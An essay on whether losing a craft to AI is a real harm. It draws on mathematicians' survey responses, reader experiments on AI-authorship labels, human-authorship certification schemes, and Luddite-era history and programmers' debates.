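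In January 2025 two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on AI. It warned that AI often makes workers adapt to the machine's pace, and can leave them less skilled, under automated surveillance and confined to repetitive tasks. Leo XIV, who became pope that May, said he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution in *Rerum Novarum* (1891). His encyclical on AI, *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), discusses the value of work and the problem of unemployment under separate headings. He writes that people must judge automation "in relation to the dignity of the human worker" and not by efficiency alone (quoted in People's World, *AFL-CIO praises Pope Leo's denunciation of AI's danger*).

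Commentators disagree about how much the encyclical adds. America Magazine (2026) takes it to mean that technology which "degrades or devalues human labor" is a loss and not progress. But Kant's distinction between price and dignity shows that a machine can reduce the value of someone's labour without reducing the value of the person. Catholic Stand's *Magnifica Humanitas* finds the chapter on work disappointing because it falls back on "the categories of 1891 and 1981", such as fair pay and unemployment. Those categories suit people who have or want an employer, but are less help in deciding what a person on full pay for life has lost.

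### Mathematicians in late 2026

Mathematicians are a good test of these distinctions because the machine's work, unlike a cut-up stocking, is not shoddy. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers open since 1859, after working with the company's model Claude for about six weeks. According to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof passed this check before any human had understood it.

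A few weeks earlier, three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, had published *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. They had planned a small questionnaire for their own department, but it spread, and 268 graduate students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts) at nearly 60 institutions answered. Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, gives the main figures:

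| Subject | Negative answers | Positive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of staying in academic mathematics | About 70% said it had fallen | 9% said it had risen |
| Getting a permanent post | 76% expected it to be harder | 7% expected it to be easier |
| Motivation to do research | 77% felt less | 10% felt more |
| Using AI for research | 55% disliked it | 31% liked it |

The best-known result, the 70%, is about career prospects over "the last couple of months". A student who loved mathematics as much as ever could have given the same answer because she expected fewer jobs. The answers on motivation are closer to the Luddite objection, but people may also lose motivation because they see no career ahead. People who were upset may also have been keener to respond. But almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, so the mood may have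 worsened since.

Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* distinguishes the threat to mathematicians' careers from the threat to their function, which includes upholding standards of proof. AI could reduce the number of jobs but leave the function more important than ever, or it could erode the function while the jobs remain. The mathematicians themselves have separate worries about jobs, credit, understanding and self-respect.

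The worry about jobs is partly about cost. One survey respondent compared the cost of a postdoc, $40,000 a year, with $2,000 of AI computing for a professor. About 17% of respondents were paying $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription, which DeepTech attributes mostly to fear of falling behind. A guaranteed income would remove most of this worry.

Credit is harder to replace with money, though much depends on how people behave. The survey's appendix describes a visitor who joined a research group at the whiteboard, where they all agreed to work on a problem without AI. A few days later he emailed the group's leader a complete AI-generated proof. In Monash Lens' *Generative AI has changed mathematics forever. Where to from here?*, a mathematician describes how a man called Aluna overtook his team with a method generated by ChatGPT. The team would have needed months to develop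 the method themselves, and Aluna's computation took 43 hours. Aluna then invited them to write a joint paper. Both teams were overtaken by someone using AI, but only the first had reason to feel betrayed. Some respondents now avoid discussing unfinished work or listing future research directions in their papers, so such behaviour also harms people who have not experienced it directly.

When the survey asked why people had chosen mathematics, the most common reasons were understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty. Solving problems came third. More than half said they would leave if research became only "proof digestion", the work of explaining proofs that machines had found, even though AI proofs would give them more to understand. Some had practical reasons, doubting that anyone would pay for digestion or that even this work would remain for people to do. But one respondent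 compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is sound, but someone who has never touched the rock in the valley will not know why the bridge has to be there. Respondents like this one want the understanding that comes from searching for a proof, which reading a finished one may not provide.

Woodruff has told *Scientific American* about a young colleague who felt useless, which in Sachs's terms is a loss of self-esteem. The respondents' complaints about senior colleagues are more about self-respect. Some doctoral students who took questions to their supervisors were told to ask an AI, and one young researcher had repeatedly received AI-generated proofs that professors wanted him to check. Some joked bitterly that they had become tools for finding the AI's mistakes. Their professors could fix these problems without giving up AI.

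### Grief, welcome and career stage

Mathematicians disagree about how to respond to AI. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) contrasts the views of Weinreich and Terence Tao. Weinreich called for "total opposition to artificial mathematics" and wanted departments to reserve posts for people who avoid AI. Tao thinks mathematicians have to "let go of conventional assumptions of what intellect is". In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal warned of a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field, as Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*. They objected to companies that treat unsolved problems only as tests for their models.

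Aougab (2026) writes in *Navigating the AI crisis* that mathematics is "by definition a human practice", so a world in which only machines produced theorems would have no mathematics. A definition cannot show whether such a world would be worse, but his other argument does not depend on it. He argues that people need time and opportunity to study mathematics if they are to pursue for themselves whatever purpose they think it has. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu writes as a student who found joy and friendships at summer camps while "struggling with hard problems together". Such camps could continue, although children may be less eager to attend if the subject no longer leads to later opportunities.

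Baker's *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) is more welcoming of AI. Baker has used AI to prove new theorems, write software and proofread exams, and he calls it a fantastic tool "at this stage in my career". He also wants mathematicians to protect what matters before AI irreversibly destroys it. The Fields medallist Shing-Tung Yau called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis a good omen, and expects taste in choosing problems to become the human ability that machines are least able to replace.

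Baker's remark about his career suggests that people with secure posts find it easier to be enthusiastic. To explore this, Hagen (2026) asked mathematicians about their economic position as well as their feelings in *Informal questionnaire for researchers*, which he did not intend as a rigorous survey. Security cannot be the whole explanation, because many of the Fields medallists who signed the declaration have secure jobs. They also have reputations that machines cannot take away. A student has yet to prove anything that people will remember, and a guaranteed income would provide the same security but not the reputation.

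### Testing whether authors understand their work

Some institutions are changing what they reward. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has adopted experimental rules for 2027. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each author may submit at most five. Every listed author must be human. Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it. An author must explain each paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.

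STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives practical reasons for these rules. AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important problems without understanding them, and a conference is of little use if speakers cannot answer basic questions. The committee also feared a flood of papers. It expected 1,200 to 1,600, up from about 800 at each of the previous two conferences. STOC's public list shows 1,665, even with the limit of five.

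Reviewers still judge mainly the paper, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper "solely due to the quality of the talk". This could penalise a nervous speaker who understands her proof perfectly. The video rewards understanding, but it cannot show who found the proof, since an author may have studied an AI's argument until she could explain it well.

Similar proposals concern hiring. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026) describes a group of theory faculty who want hiring committees to consider a candidate's earlier works and at most three from July 2026 onward, and to test how well the candidate understands them. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose relying less on papers alone and more on talks, discussion and oral examination. They want mathematicians to give up an "ownership culture" of being first and to honour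 judgement, communication and deep understanding instead. The German mathematician Moritz Kaßmann told the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that his profession should give more weight to clear explanation, building a community and opening up new directions.

Acemoglu doubted that anyone could deliberately change what a whole society esteems. A profession has a better chance, because its committees decide whom to publish and hire. If they reward understanding, a young mathematician can still earn esteem for something she does herself, even when a machine found the theorem first. But this only changes who gets the available posts, and a candidate who explains her work brilliantly may still lose to someone who explains it slightly better. It also doesn't help a person who went into mathematics to discover things nobody had known.

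## Whether things made by people are worth more

People who have never practised a trade can also object to automation, because they use what it produces. They may have three different complaints about something a machine made:

1. It is worse than what a person would have made.
2. The seller passes it off as something it is not.
3. It lacks a kind of value because no person made it.

The framework knitters objected that cut-ups were poor goods and a fraud on buyers. Better machines and accurate labels would remove both objections. Suppose a reader equally enjoys two accurately labelled novels, one written by a person and the other by an AI system. If she still thinks the human novel is worth more, she must believe that its origin matters in itself.

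### Judging the work without a label

The complaint about quality is best tested blind, since people cannot react to a label they have not seen. In autumn 2024 the blog Astral Codex Ten showed its readers 50 pictures, 24 by human artists and 26 made with AI, and asked them which were which. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The median score was 60%, against 50% for guessing. Six of the ten pictures most often chosen as favourites were AI-made. The organiser had screened out AI images with obvious defects, so the test does not show how good AI pictures usually are.

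People also tended to believe that a human had made the pictures they liked. They called their own favourite human-made 77% of the time, while other people said this of the same pictures 55% of the time. The gap was about as large for AI-made favourites as for human ones. Among the respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and four in five of those thought a human had made it. People may have taken their pleasure as evidence of a human artist, or enjoyed a picture more because they already thought a human had made it. Chen and colleagues could not separate these explanations. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), a small music study, similarly found that 32 of the 34 listeners who preferred an AI-generated calm track thought a person had composed it.

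With prose, the answer depends on the reader. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared AI writing with that of expert human writers. When the AI worked only from a prompt, 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred the human text, while 516 general readers had no clear preference on style and rated the AI's writing quality higher. Once the AI had trained on copyrighted books, readers preferred its writing. The readers with graduate training agreed with one another far more than the general readers did, which suggests they noticed real differences. The complaint about quality therefore still held for some systems in 2025, but it depends on how good the systems are.

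Deception is a more persistent problem, because a seller can mislead buyers about excellent work too. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) describes a gap between readers, who expect writers to disclose their use of AI, and writers, who tend not to. A reader who loved a book can still fairly complain that its writer didn't disclose using AI, but one sentence on the copyright page would have met that complaint.

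### Ted Chiang on choices and intention

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has defended the view that origin matters. In his *New Yorker* essay *Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art* (2024), he makes one argument about choices and another about communication.

Chiang describes art as the result of many choices. By his rough count, a ten-thousand-word story requires about ten thousand of them, but someone who types a hundred-word prompt makes only about a hundred. The program must fill in the rest, either by averaging what other writers have done, which is bland, or by imitating one of them, which is derivative. This is an argument about quality. In 2024, Chiang thought AI fiction was "terrible", but blind comparisons have since weakened that claim.

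His argument about communication does not depend on quality:

1. To use language is to intend to communicate something.
2. A language model produces sentences without any such intention.
3. So if a model produces the words "I'm sorry", nobody has apologised.
4. A novel, painting or film is also an act of communication between its maker and an audience.
5. Therefore a work that nobody meant lacks something that even an unoriginal human work can have.

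Chiang's best example is an advertisement that Google showed during the 2024 Olympics and then withdrew after complaints. In it, a father used Google's AI, Gemini, to write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. A letter the girl wrote herself would have been worth receiving because she meant it, even if it wasn't eloquent.

The argument is convincing for fan letters and apologies but weak for pump manuals. An engineer reading a translated manual needs to know which valve to close, and the translator's sincerity doesn't affect that. Even with pictures, people can value one that nobody meant anything by, just as they value a sunset. If Chiang answers that a sunset isn't art, his argument shows only that an AI picture isn't art in his sense. The picture could still be just as good to look at. The argument's second step is also a claim about present systems, so the argument wouldn't count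 against the work of a future system that had something it wanted to tell people.

In a later interview published by TU Dresden, Chiang calls generative AI "a dilution of intention", because people put in little and get out a lot. He imagines a machine that makes a new, profoundly moving picture every time someone presses a button, and suggests that nobody could respond to every one with rapture. He is probably right, but the thought experiment may show only that people tire of abundance. Visitors to a large museum also feel less by the tenth room, even though people painted everything there.

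### Forgeries and false memoirs

In 1937 the art historian Abraham Bredius hailed a newly discovered painting as a masterpiece by Vermeer. Han van Meegeren, a Dutch forger, later confessed to painting it. The painting looked the same after the confession, but few people admired it as they had before.

Much of that reaction was to the lie. Suppose instead that a workshop sells an exact copy of a real Vermeer, clearly marked as a copy. Most people would still rather see the original, partly because Vermeer handled it and partly because he worked out the composition, which the copyist only had to follow. The comparison shows that people can reasonably care about origin even when they can see no difference. It also answers the objection that readers often cannot tell who wrote a text, since nobody thinks a forgery becomes genuine when experts fail to spot it. But an AI picture labelled as such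 is not passed off as anybody's work, and people can care about the origin of a Vermeer without caring about the origin of every poster.

A novel has no single original as a painting does, because every accurate printing is equally the novel. For books, a false memoir is a closer comparison. A reader who learns that the author of a war memoir never left home can no longer trust it as a witness's account, although the text is unchanged. An AI-written memoir of an invented soldier would have the same defect. Labelling it fiction would be honest, but would not make it a witness's account. Origin therefore matters most where a reader relies on the author having seen, lived through or meant something.

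### Effort as part of what people admire

Ruskin valued the signs of a workman's thought above a perfect finish. People also admire effort itself. A matchstick model of a cathedral is impressive mainly because somebody spent years on it, and an identical one made by a machine in a minute would be much less so. Most goods are not valued this way, since buyers don't pay extra for a stocking just because the knitter worked slowly.

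Chiang accepts that effort does not guarantee good writing, but says that any writing that deserves a reader's attention took its writer effort. This goes too far, because a notice that a bridge has collapsed deserves attention even if an automatic system wrote it.

Readers seem to assume that a story took longer to write when it carries a human name. In an experiment reported in *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), 254 Americans each read one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by the AI model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some readers saw an invented human author's name, some saw Claude's, and some saw no author. They typically guessed that the story had taken 148 minutes to write with the human name, 75 with no name and 6 with Claude's. Under every label, readers who guessed a longer time tended to enjoy the story more. They may have admired the effort, or they may have assumed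 that a story they enjoyed had taken longer.

### Photography and people who direct AI

Critics once dismissed photography in similar terms. The poet Charles Baudelaire wrote in 1859 that it was a refuge for failed painters. Chiang answers that people saw no art in photography until they realised how many choices a photographer makes, and that typing a short prompt offers far fewer.

Chiang allows for exceptions. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with the image generator DALL-E 2, repeatedly revising his prompts, to arrive at twenty for an exhibition. Chiang thinks a person with such detailed control could deserve to be called an artist. His objection is therefore to getting a great deal from very little effort, and he doubts that companies will build tools that demand as much work as Miller put in, because they sell ease. Wong (2024), in *Ted Chiang Is Wrong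 About AI Art*, replied that AI art is real, though not revolutionary.

The history of photography shows that people can make art with a machine, though not every snapshot is art. The same is true of images generated from prompts. If Miller chose an image because it expressed what he wanted to say, he communicated something to his audience, even though DALL-E 2 had no intention of doing so.

Some people, including the publishing commentator Jane Friedman, want to judge a work "based on output, not process". A writer who disclosed using AI and still won a medal at the IBPA book awards quotes her in Fortune (2026). Her rule is sensible for a manual, but for a memoir it assumes the answer, because the dispute is over whether the process is part of what readers value. The Prix Pascal, a new French award for a manuscript written with AI, takes the opposite approach and requires entrants to disclose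 their tools and methods (The Bookseller, *New literary prize Prix Pascal launches in France*).

### The same work under different labels

Researchers can isolate the effect of a work's origin by giving people the same work with different labels. Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, did this with creative writing in 16 experiments between March 2023 and June 2024. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an article from Michigan Ross, Berg's business school. Nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced the penalty, including changing the story's perspective and describing the AI in more human terms. In one experiment with prize-winning stories by human writers, readers who believed that a person had written them with AI's help marked them down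 almost exactly as much as readers who believed that AI had written them alone.

*AI Bias for Creative Writing* (Abel and Johnson, 2025) measured what people would pay for a story as well as how they rated it, since giving a rating costs nothing. Its 654 American participants read the first part of a story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half knew this, and the other half believed Brown had written it. Everyone then stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending. The researchers set a price at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much bought the ending at that price. Because their offers didn't affect the price, participants had no reason to offer more or less than the ending was worth to them.

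The AI label clearly lowered ratings but hardly affected offers, which averaged about 18 cents in both groups. More than a third of participants said they would have paid more for human writing, or less for AI writing, but the label made no significant difference to their offers either. Abel and Johnson asked for offers halfway through, when people may have wanted to know the ending regardless of who wrote it, so the result does not show that people would pick up an AI-written book in a shop.

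Surveys may not show what people would actually pay. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but none of them had to pay. In the experimental market described in *Creative destruction* (2026), people valued AI-designed games above human-designed ones, and by almost the same amount when they knew no human had been involved. Games may be an easy case for AI, since players mostly want to have fun. *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025) compared music labelled as AI-generated, music labelled as coming from soundtracks, and unlabelled music.

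| Study | Participants | Work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raj and colleagues | 27,491 | Creative writing | Ratings 6.2% lower with the AI label |
| Abel and Johnson | 654 | Story | Ratings 0.28 standard deviations lower with the AI label; offers differed by 0.2 cents |
| Todasco and Cesare | 254 | Very short story | 4.72 out of 7 with a human name, 4.52 with Claude's, 4.37 with none; differences could be chance |
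| *Perception of AI-Generated Music* | 178 | Music | Liking 3.15 with the soundtrack label, 2.87 with the AI label, 2.89 with none |
| *Creative destruction* | Not comparable | Games | AI games worth 6.8 cents more without labels, 6.0 cents more with them |

The null result from Todasco and Cesare does not contradict the larger studies, because 254 people were too few to detect a small effect. Together, the experiments suggest that an AI label usually makes people think slightly less of creative work, but there is little evidence so far that it makes them pay less.

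### Value or prejudice

Rating the same text lower when it is credited to AI is partly prejudice. In Abel and Johnson's experiment, readers who knew that GPT-4 had written the story found it more predictable and less atmospheric than readers who thought Brown had written it. Both groups read the same sentences, so the label must have distorted somebody's judgement. But the readers who knew about GPT-4 had been told the truth, and Brown's name may have led the others to rate the story too highly. The music study also suggests that a label can raise ratings, since people liked the music about as much with the AI label as with no label, but more with the soundtrack label. A soundtrack label also suggests a professional composer, though, so the increase may not reflect a preference for humans as such.

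Readers also found the story less authentic when they knew that GPT-4 had written it, and this need not be a mistake. Whether a narrator sounds like someone speaking from experience depends partly on whether a person wrote the story. Someone who throws away an AI-written letter of condolence because she wanted her friend's sympathy is not prejudiced, though she would be if she insisted that its grammar was worse.

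People's reasons for preferring human work also differ. Of Abel and Johnson's participants who said they would pay more for human writing, 81% called it more meaningful and 64% cared about writers' livelihoods. Giving every writer full pay for life would remove the worry about livelihoods but not the belief that human writing is more meaningful. That belief is reasonable when the reader wants to hear from somebody. A general rule that human-made things are worth more is much harder to defend, and a person who dislikes AI art but loves an AI picture has a reason to give up that rule.

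### What a human-authorship certificate checks

A reader who cares about origin needs a label she can trust. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, began certifying books as "Human Authored" in January 2025. By March 2026 more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to Lit Hub. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* sets out what authors may do:

| Use of AI | Rule |
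|---|---|
| Correcting spelling and grammar word by word | Allowed |
| Making an index or suggesting a title | Allowed |
| Brainstorming and outlining | Allowed only at a very high level |
| Developing characters and plot | Outside the spirit of the scheme |
| Rewriting whole sentences | Not allowed |
| Making the cover art | Not allowed |

The Guild verifies the author's identity, limits how many new titles an author can register in a year and publishes a searchable database. The author signs an agreement that the text is human-written, and the Guild can take legal action against anyone who breaks it. The Guild does not examine the book, because it knows of no reliable test for AI-generated text. It rejects the description "honor system", pointing out that publishers also rely on authors' signed promises that their work is original. But someone can expose a plagiarist by finding the book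 he copied. AI-generated text usually has no such original, and the threat of legal action is a weak deterrent if nobody can prove that an author broke the agreement.

Similar schemes have spread. In Britain, the Society of Authors offers a logo that authors and publishers can download (Waring, *Should we label books as written by humans?*, 2026). The Writers' Union of Canada opened certification to its almost 3,000 members in November 2026 and permits AI for tasks such as research and outlining (Entangled Text, *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels*, 2026). The label can therefore cover somewhat different practices in different countries. In music, Hypebot's *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026) argues that labels for human-made work need independent certification.

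The British company Books by People tries to check more. Its *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* describes a short review of the author's account of writing the book, the manuscript's history and a "signature analysis". Five publishers have joined, and the first certified books are due by the end of 2026, according to *買書還要驗明正身？* (2026) from the Taiwanese news agency 中央社. The UK Intellectual Property Office has registered the mark and approved its rules, but does not inspect individual books. Drafts and revisions are better evidence than a signature because faking them takes work, though an author could ask an AI for rough drafts too. To find out how well such a review works, someone would have to submit books of known origin and count the mistakes.

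False accusations of using AI can also ruin honest writers. Hachette withdrew Mia Ballard's horror novel *Shy Girl* over suspicions of AI use, though Ballard denies using AI to write it. In The Book (and Bird) Room's *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026), a member of the team behind the Canadian scheme complains about a "gotcha" trend, in which people secretly run other writers' work through AI detectors and publicly accuse them. A signed certificate lets a writer answer such an accusation, though it cannot prove that she didn't use AI.

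Entangled Text reports that Austrian publishers rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and instead adopted a model contract that requires disclosure of AI use. If publishers passed these details on, readers would learn more than they would from a sticker. For example, someone choosing a memoir could see whether the author had used AI to check dates or to invent childhood events.

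## Whether losing a craft gives workers a claim on others

A bookseller can lose everything she enjoyed about her work when a better bookshop opens across the street, and nobody has wronged her. Losing a craft to a machine may be no different. To get from "this worker has lost something of value" to "others should slow, change or pay for the machine", a defender of the Luddite objection needs further premises:

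1. The worker had a right to what she lost, or good reason to rely on keeping it.
2. Others could prevent the loss, or make up for it, at a reasonable cost to themselves.
3. The worker is in a position to complain, because she has not done the same thing to other people.
4. Employers or the state may act on the complaint, although people disagree about what makes work good.

The first premise is false if it means that workers have a right to a particular job. Gheaus and Herzog, who treat the goods of work as a matter of justice, say nobody has such a right. They object to economies that leave people no chance to gain these goods, either in their jobs or outside them, when a different arrangement is possible. By this standard, a translator who spends all week approving a machine's drafts has a stronger complaint than one laid off on full pay.

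A claim based on workers' reliance on existing rules is easier to defend than a claim that they have a right to their craft. A framework knitter gave up seven years of ordinary wages because the law and the trade both required it, and then Parliament repealed the law. A programmer who taught herself from online tutorials may have had high hopes, but nobody had promised her anything. The knitter therefore had the stronger claim, though it covered only people who had already trained, because a boy who began an apprenticeship after the repeal knew the risk.

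### Buyers and the New Bridge

In a Manchester handbill of March 1812, reproduced in full in the National Archives' *Fellow Weavers*, "An Old Weaver" challenges the second premise on behalf of buyers. He asks one trade after another whether machinery has injured it. Colliers dig the coal for the steam engines, canal-diggers cut the canals that carry the goods, and smiths and carpenters get cheaper clothes. He admits that "here and there one man has less employment", but asks, "When all but a few receive benefit, what right have those few to complain?"

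He makes two separate arguments. One is a count of winners and losers, and the other is about fairness. He asks, "Which of us will not go to the cheap baker"? On this second argument, a weaver who buys the cheapest bread he can find has accepted the rule that now hurts him.

He draws on both arguments when he compares machine-breakers to the ferrymen who rioted over the New Bridge. Before the bridge opened, people had to go some miles out of their way to cross by the Old Bridge or pay to take a ferry. Wind or tide could stop the ferry, and horses often went lame getting on board. The New Bridge spared thousands of people this trouble.

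The story gives a good reason not to let ferrymen stop a bridge, but it doesn't show that they should get no compensation. Suppose the bridge is worth £1 a year to each of 10,000 travellers and costs each of 20 ferrymen £50 a year. The travellers gain £10,000 a year in total and the ferrymen lose £1,000. Charging each traveller two shillings a year would cover the ferrymen's loss and still leave each traveller 18 shillings better off. The Old Weaver never considers that the more buyers gain from a machine, the more easily they can afford to compensate the people it hurts. Money would not give a ferryman back the daily use of a hard-won skill, but stopping the bridge to preserve that use would still cost the travellers £10,000 a year.

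*The loom-maker's luddism*, an essay by a programmer who defends automation, tries to show how much buyers gained from textile machinery by quoting an estimate that a medieval shirt took 579 hours to make by hand: 500 for spinning, 72 for weaving and 7 for sewing. At the American minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, the labour would cost about $4,200. The spinning figure is very rough, since a slower spinner would have needed 2,250 hours. The estimate also covers far more work than the Luddites were fighting over. Machines had taken over much of the spinning before 1811, so a Luddite victory could have preserved some of the hand weaving but would not have brought back the hand spinning.

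Some programmers reply that buyers did not really gain. The essay *Rolling the ladder up behind us* accuses factory owners of making fortunes from "terrible cloth" that people had to keep replacing, and mentions a 2022 conference hoodie whose sleeves are already wearing out. The hoodie is weak evidence about the industrial revolution, and *The loom-maker's luddism* cites research finding that the best fabrics fell in price the most, by almost 90%. The reply is stronger for cut-ups, because some buyers mistook them for shaped stockings.

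Generative AI benefits a new group of people, those who can now make things they once lacked the skill to make. In October 2026 Willison posted a passage explaining that even simple programming puzzles used to pay well because "regular people just couldn't do it". Now a choir secretary can describe a rehearsal planner and have an AI system write it. In *Coding is NOT solved*, Ewerlöf (2026) argues that software engineers' understanding is still needed. But he expects the price of most software to collapse, and he says people don't need to read the code of personal software, which he considers a growing category.

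The choir secretary has probably not taken work from any programmer, because she could not have afforded one. Keeping the tool from her to protect the craft would leave her without a planner so that somebody else's skill stayed rare. The Old Weaver's argument is most convincing in her case, and less so when a company uses AI to cut its wage bill and keeps the savings, because the few who benefit may then be the owners.

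### Shutting other people out

People who defend a craft have often defended it against other workers. The evidence that the Luddites did so is limited, but some Midlands frame-breakers destroyed frames because women worked them, and Jones's description of the croppers as an elite suggests a similar motive. Goedecke (2026), in *Software engineers don't get to be Luddites about AI*, accuses the Luddites of "a kind of proto-fascism" directed at unskilled immigrants and women. This is an exaggeration, at least for the framework knitters, who asked Parliament to enforce trade rules and to have goods honestly marked.

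Later craftsmen explained more openly whom they thought capable of skill. Maddison (1998), in *Labour Commodification and Skilled Selves in Late Nineteenth-Century Australia*, argues that skilled men there did not regard skill as something that anyone could learn. They thought of it as an inborn quality of adult men of north-west European descent. An engineer told a court in 1908 that blacksmiths were "not made" and needed a natural gift. Other people judged work by who had done it:

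- In 1894 an actuary said that a dress made by a tailor, who was a man, cost more than a dressmaker's because the workmanship was better.
- In 1878 an observer of bootmaking noted that a workman's wife or children could help with the parts of the finishing that took little skill.
- A writer on the furniture trade of the 1890s claimed that Chinese cabinet makers had no skill, although they could imitate.

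Maddison also finds it suspicious that so many trades had seven-year apprenticeships. If the term had reflected the difficulty of the work, it should have varied. But seven years took a boy from 14 to 21, when he legally became a man. When a government bill of 1876 would have let apprenticeships run to 23 or 24, opponents complained that "apprentice-men" were absurd.

Historians usually explain such rules as a way to keep skilled labour scarce and wages high. Maddison thinks the men were mainly protecting their idea of who they were. In 1853 a Sydney blacksmith who earned £6 a week, the market rate, said he was ashamed to take it, which is hard to explain if he only wanted the highest wage. But several of the people Maddison quotes on women and Chinese workers, including the actuary, were not craftsmen, so their remarks show what was commonly believed and only suggest what the craftsmen thought.

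If Maddison is right, his evidence supports the Luddite view that craftsmen could lose something besides income. But it also weakens the objection, because part of what they stood to lose was a rank above women, boys and Chinese workers, and nobody owes them compensation for losing that rank.

The best reply is that people can defend a standard of work without restricting who may meet it. The knitters' deputies wanted stockings marked by gauge and quality, and a woman who shaped a good stocking could have earned the same mark as a man. But a rule against colts excluded people however well they worked. The reply supports honest labels and open training, but not a limit on numbers, which keeps some people out even if it ignores sex and race. The programmer who wrote *The loom-maker's luddism* thinks such protection "looks like pushing others down to keep oneself up". The writer left college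 because of a disability, could not find a software job and works as a meat packer.

### The programmers' quarrel

Goedecke mainly disputes the third premise. In his essay of October 2026, he argues that programmers have no right to complain about AI because they have always made their living by automating other people's work. His examples include travel agencies, typing pools, video rental stores and trading-floor runners. He therefore says that programmers who identify with the Luddites are wrong to do so, since they resemble the mechanics who built the power looms. The argument was already familiar. In June 2025, Willison (2025) had quoted an essay that called programming "a field premised on automating other people's jobs away".

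Goedecke adds that the mechanics were themselves threatened in 1852, when employers could put boys and labourers on improved machines. British engineers entered a dispute with their employers, but went back to work after four months because their money had run out. Goedecke thinks people also saw them as hypocrites, and quotes *The Times*, which called their complaint "merely the cry of the handloom weavers" and "a cry against inevitable and irresistible laws". In the words he quotes, the newspaper said resistance was futile but did not accuse the engineers of hypocrisy.

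Some programmers accept his point, and *you are worth more than your work* finds it "poetic that we eventually do it to ourselves". Others say that automation was never their objection. In *AI thought experiment*, a discussion on a forum for the programming language Haskell, one participant grants that the technology may have value but objects to what it is doing to the world. Another replies that software already supported predatory advertising and automated other people's jobs.

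In *Reasons to dislike AI coding*, Lee (2026) blames the economic system in which employers use the technology. Quoting Karl Marx, he argues that owners have long tried to absorb workers' knowledge into machinery. He has little sympathy for the complaint that AI steals jobs, because he thinks programmers were paid to deliver useful software, not just to type code. A reader replied that programmers learned the ideas they needed by reading and writing code, and separately complained about "stolen knowledge". If a company trained its model on a programmer's code without permission, she could ask for payment as a supplier, whether or not she had lost her craft.

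It is also unclear who "programmers" are. Srinivasa Desikan (2026), in *Cognitive Debt and AI Vampires*, finds that the developers who benefit from AI tend to be senior and live in the Global North. A junior developer in Nairobi may have gained very little from the automation of American travel agencies. Goedecke later added a note saying that anyone who had not profited was blameless. This is fair, but it makes the argument about particular people's careers rather than the profession.

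Even if a programmer did profit from automating other people's work, hypocrisy doesn't make her complaint false. A filing clerk who lost her job to a database could make the same complaint without hypocrisy, and it would be just as true or false coming from the programmer. To be consistent, the programmer can either accept that nobody owes her anything or decide that people owed the clerk something too. Goedecke considers only a harsher version of the second option, in which programmers who think automation is wrong should let it destroy their own jobs as well. But if both the clerk and the programmer should have had a year's notice, refusing it to the programmer doesn't help the clerk. The third premise is therefore unnecessary. A programmer only has to claim no more for herself than she would grant to the people whose work she automated.

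*The loom-maker's luddism* suggests that talk of craft may disguise a wish to keep "high salaries and cushy jobs". Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) offer some evidence against this in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, where they argue that AI had not caused mass layoffs among software engineers by June 2026, even though it was better at programming than at most other work. Many upset programmers therefore still had their jobs and salaries, although they may have been afraid of losing them. In *coders after ai* (2026), Anil Dash writes that coders are used to learning new skills, but that this change affects their sense of self-worth more directly.

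### Whether the state may favour good work

Many liberals think the state should be neutral between ideas of a good life. If the state taxed machine translation so that translators could keep an interesting job, readers who only wanted cheap books would be paying for somebody else's ideal. In 1987 the philosopher Richard Arneson objected on these grounds to a right to meaningful work, which he said "arbitrarily privileges that good and those people who favor it".

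Workers in the same trade disagree about what is good in it. The developer Les Orchard, quoted in Willison (2026), divides programmers into craft-lovers and "make-it-go people". Before AI, both groups did the same work, so nobody could see the difference. A law that protected writing code by hand would please the craft-lovers and annoy the make-it-go people.

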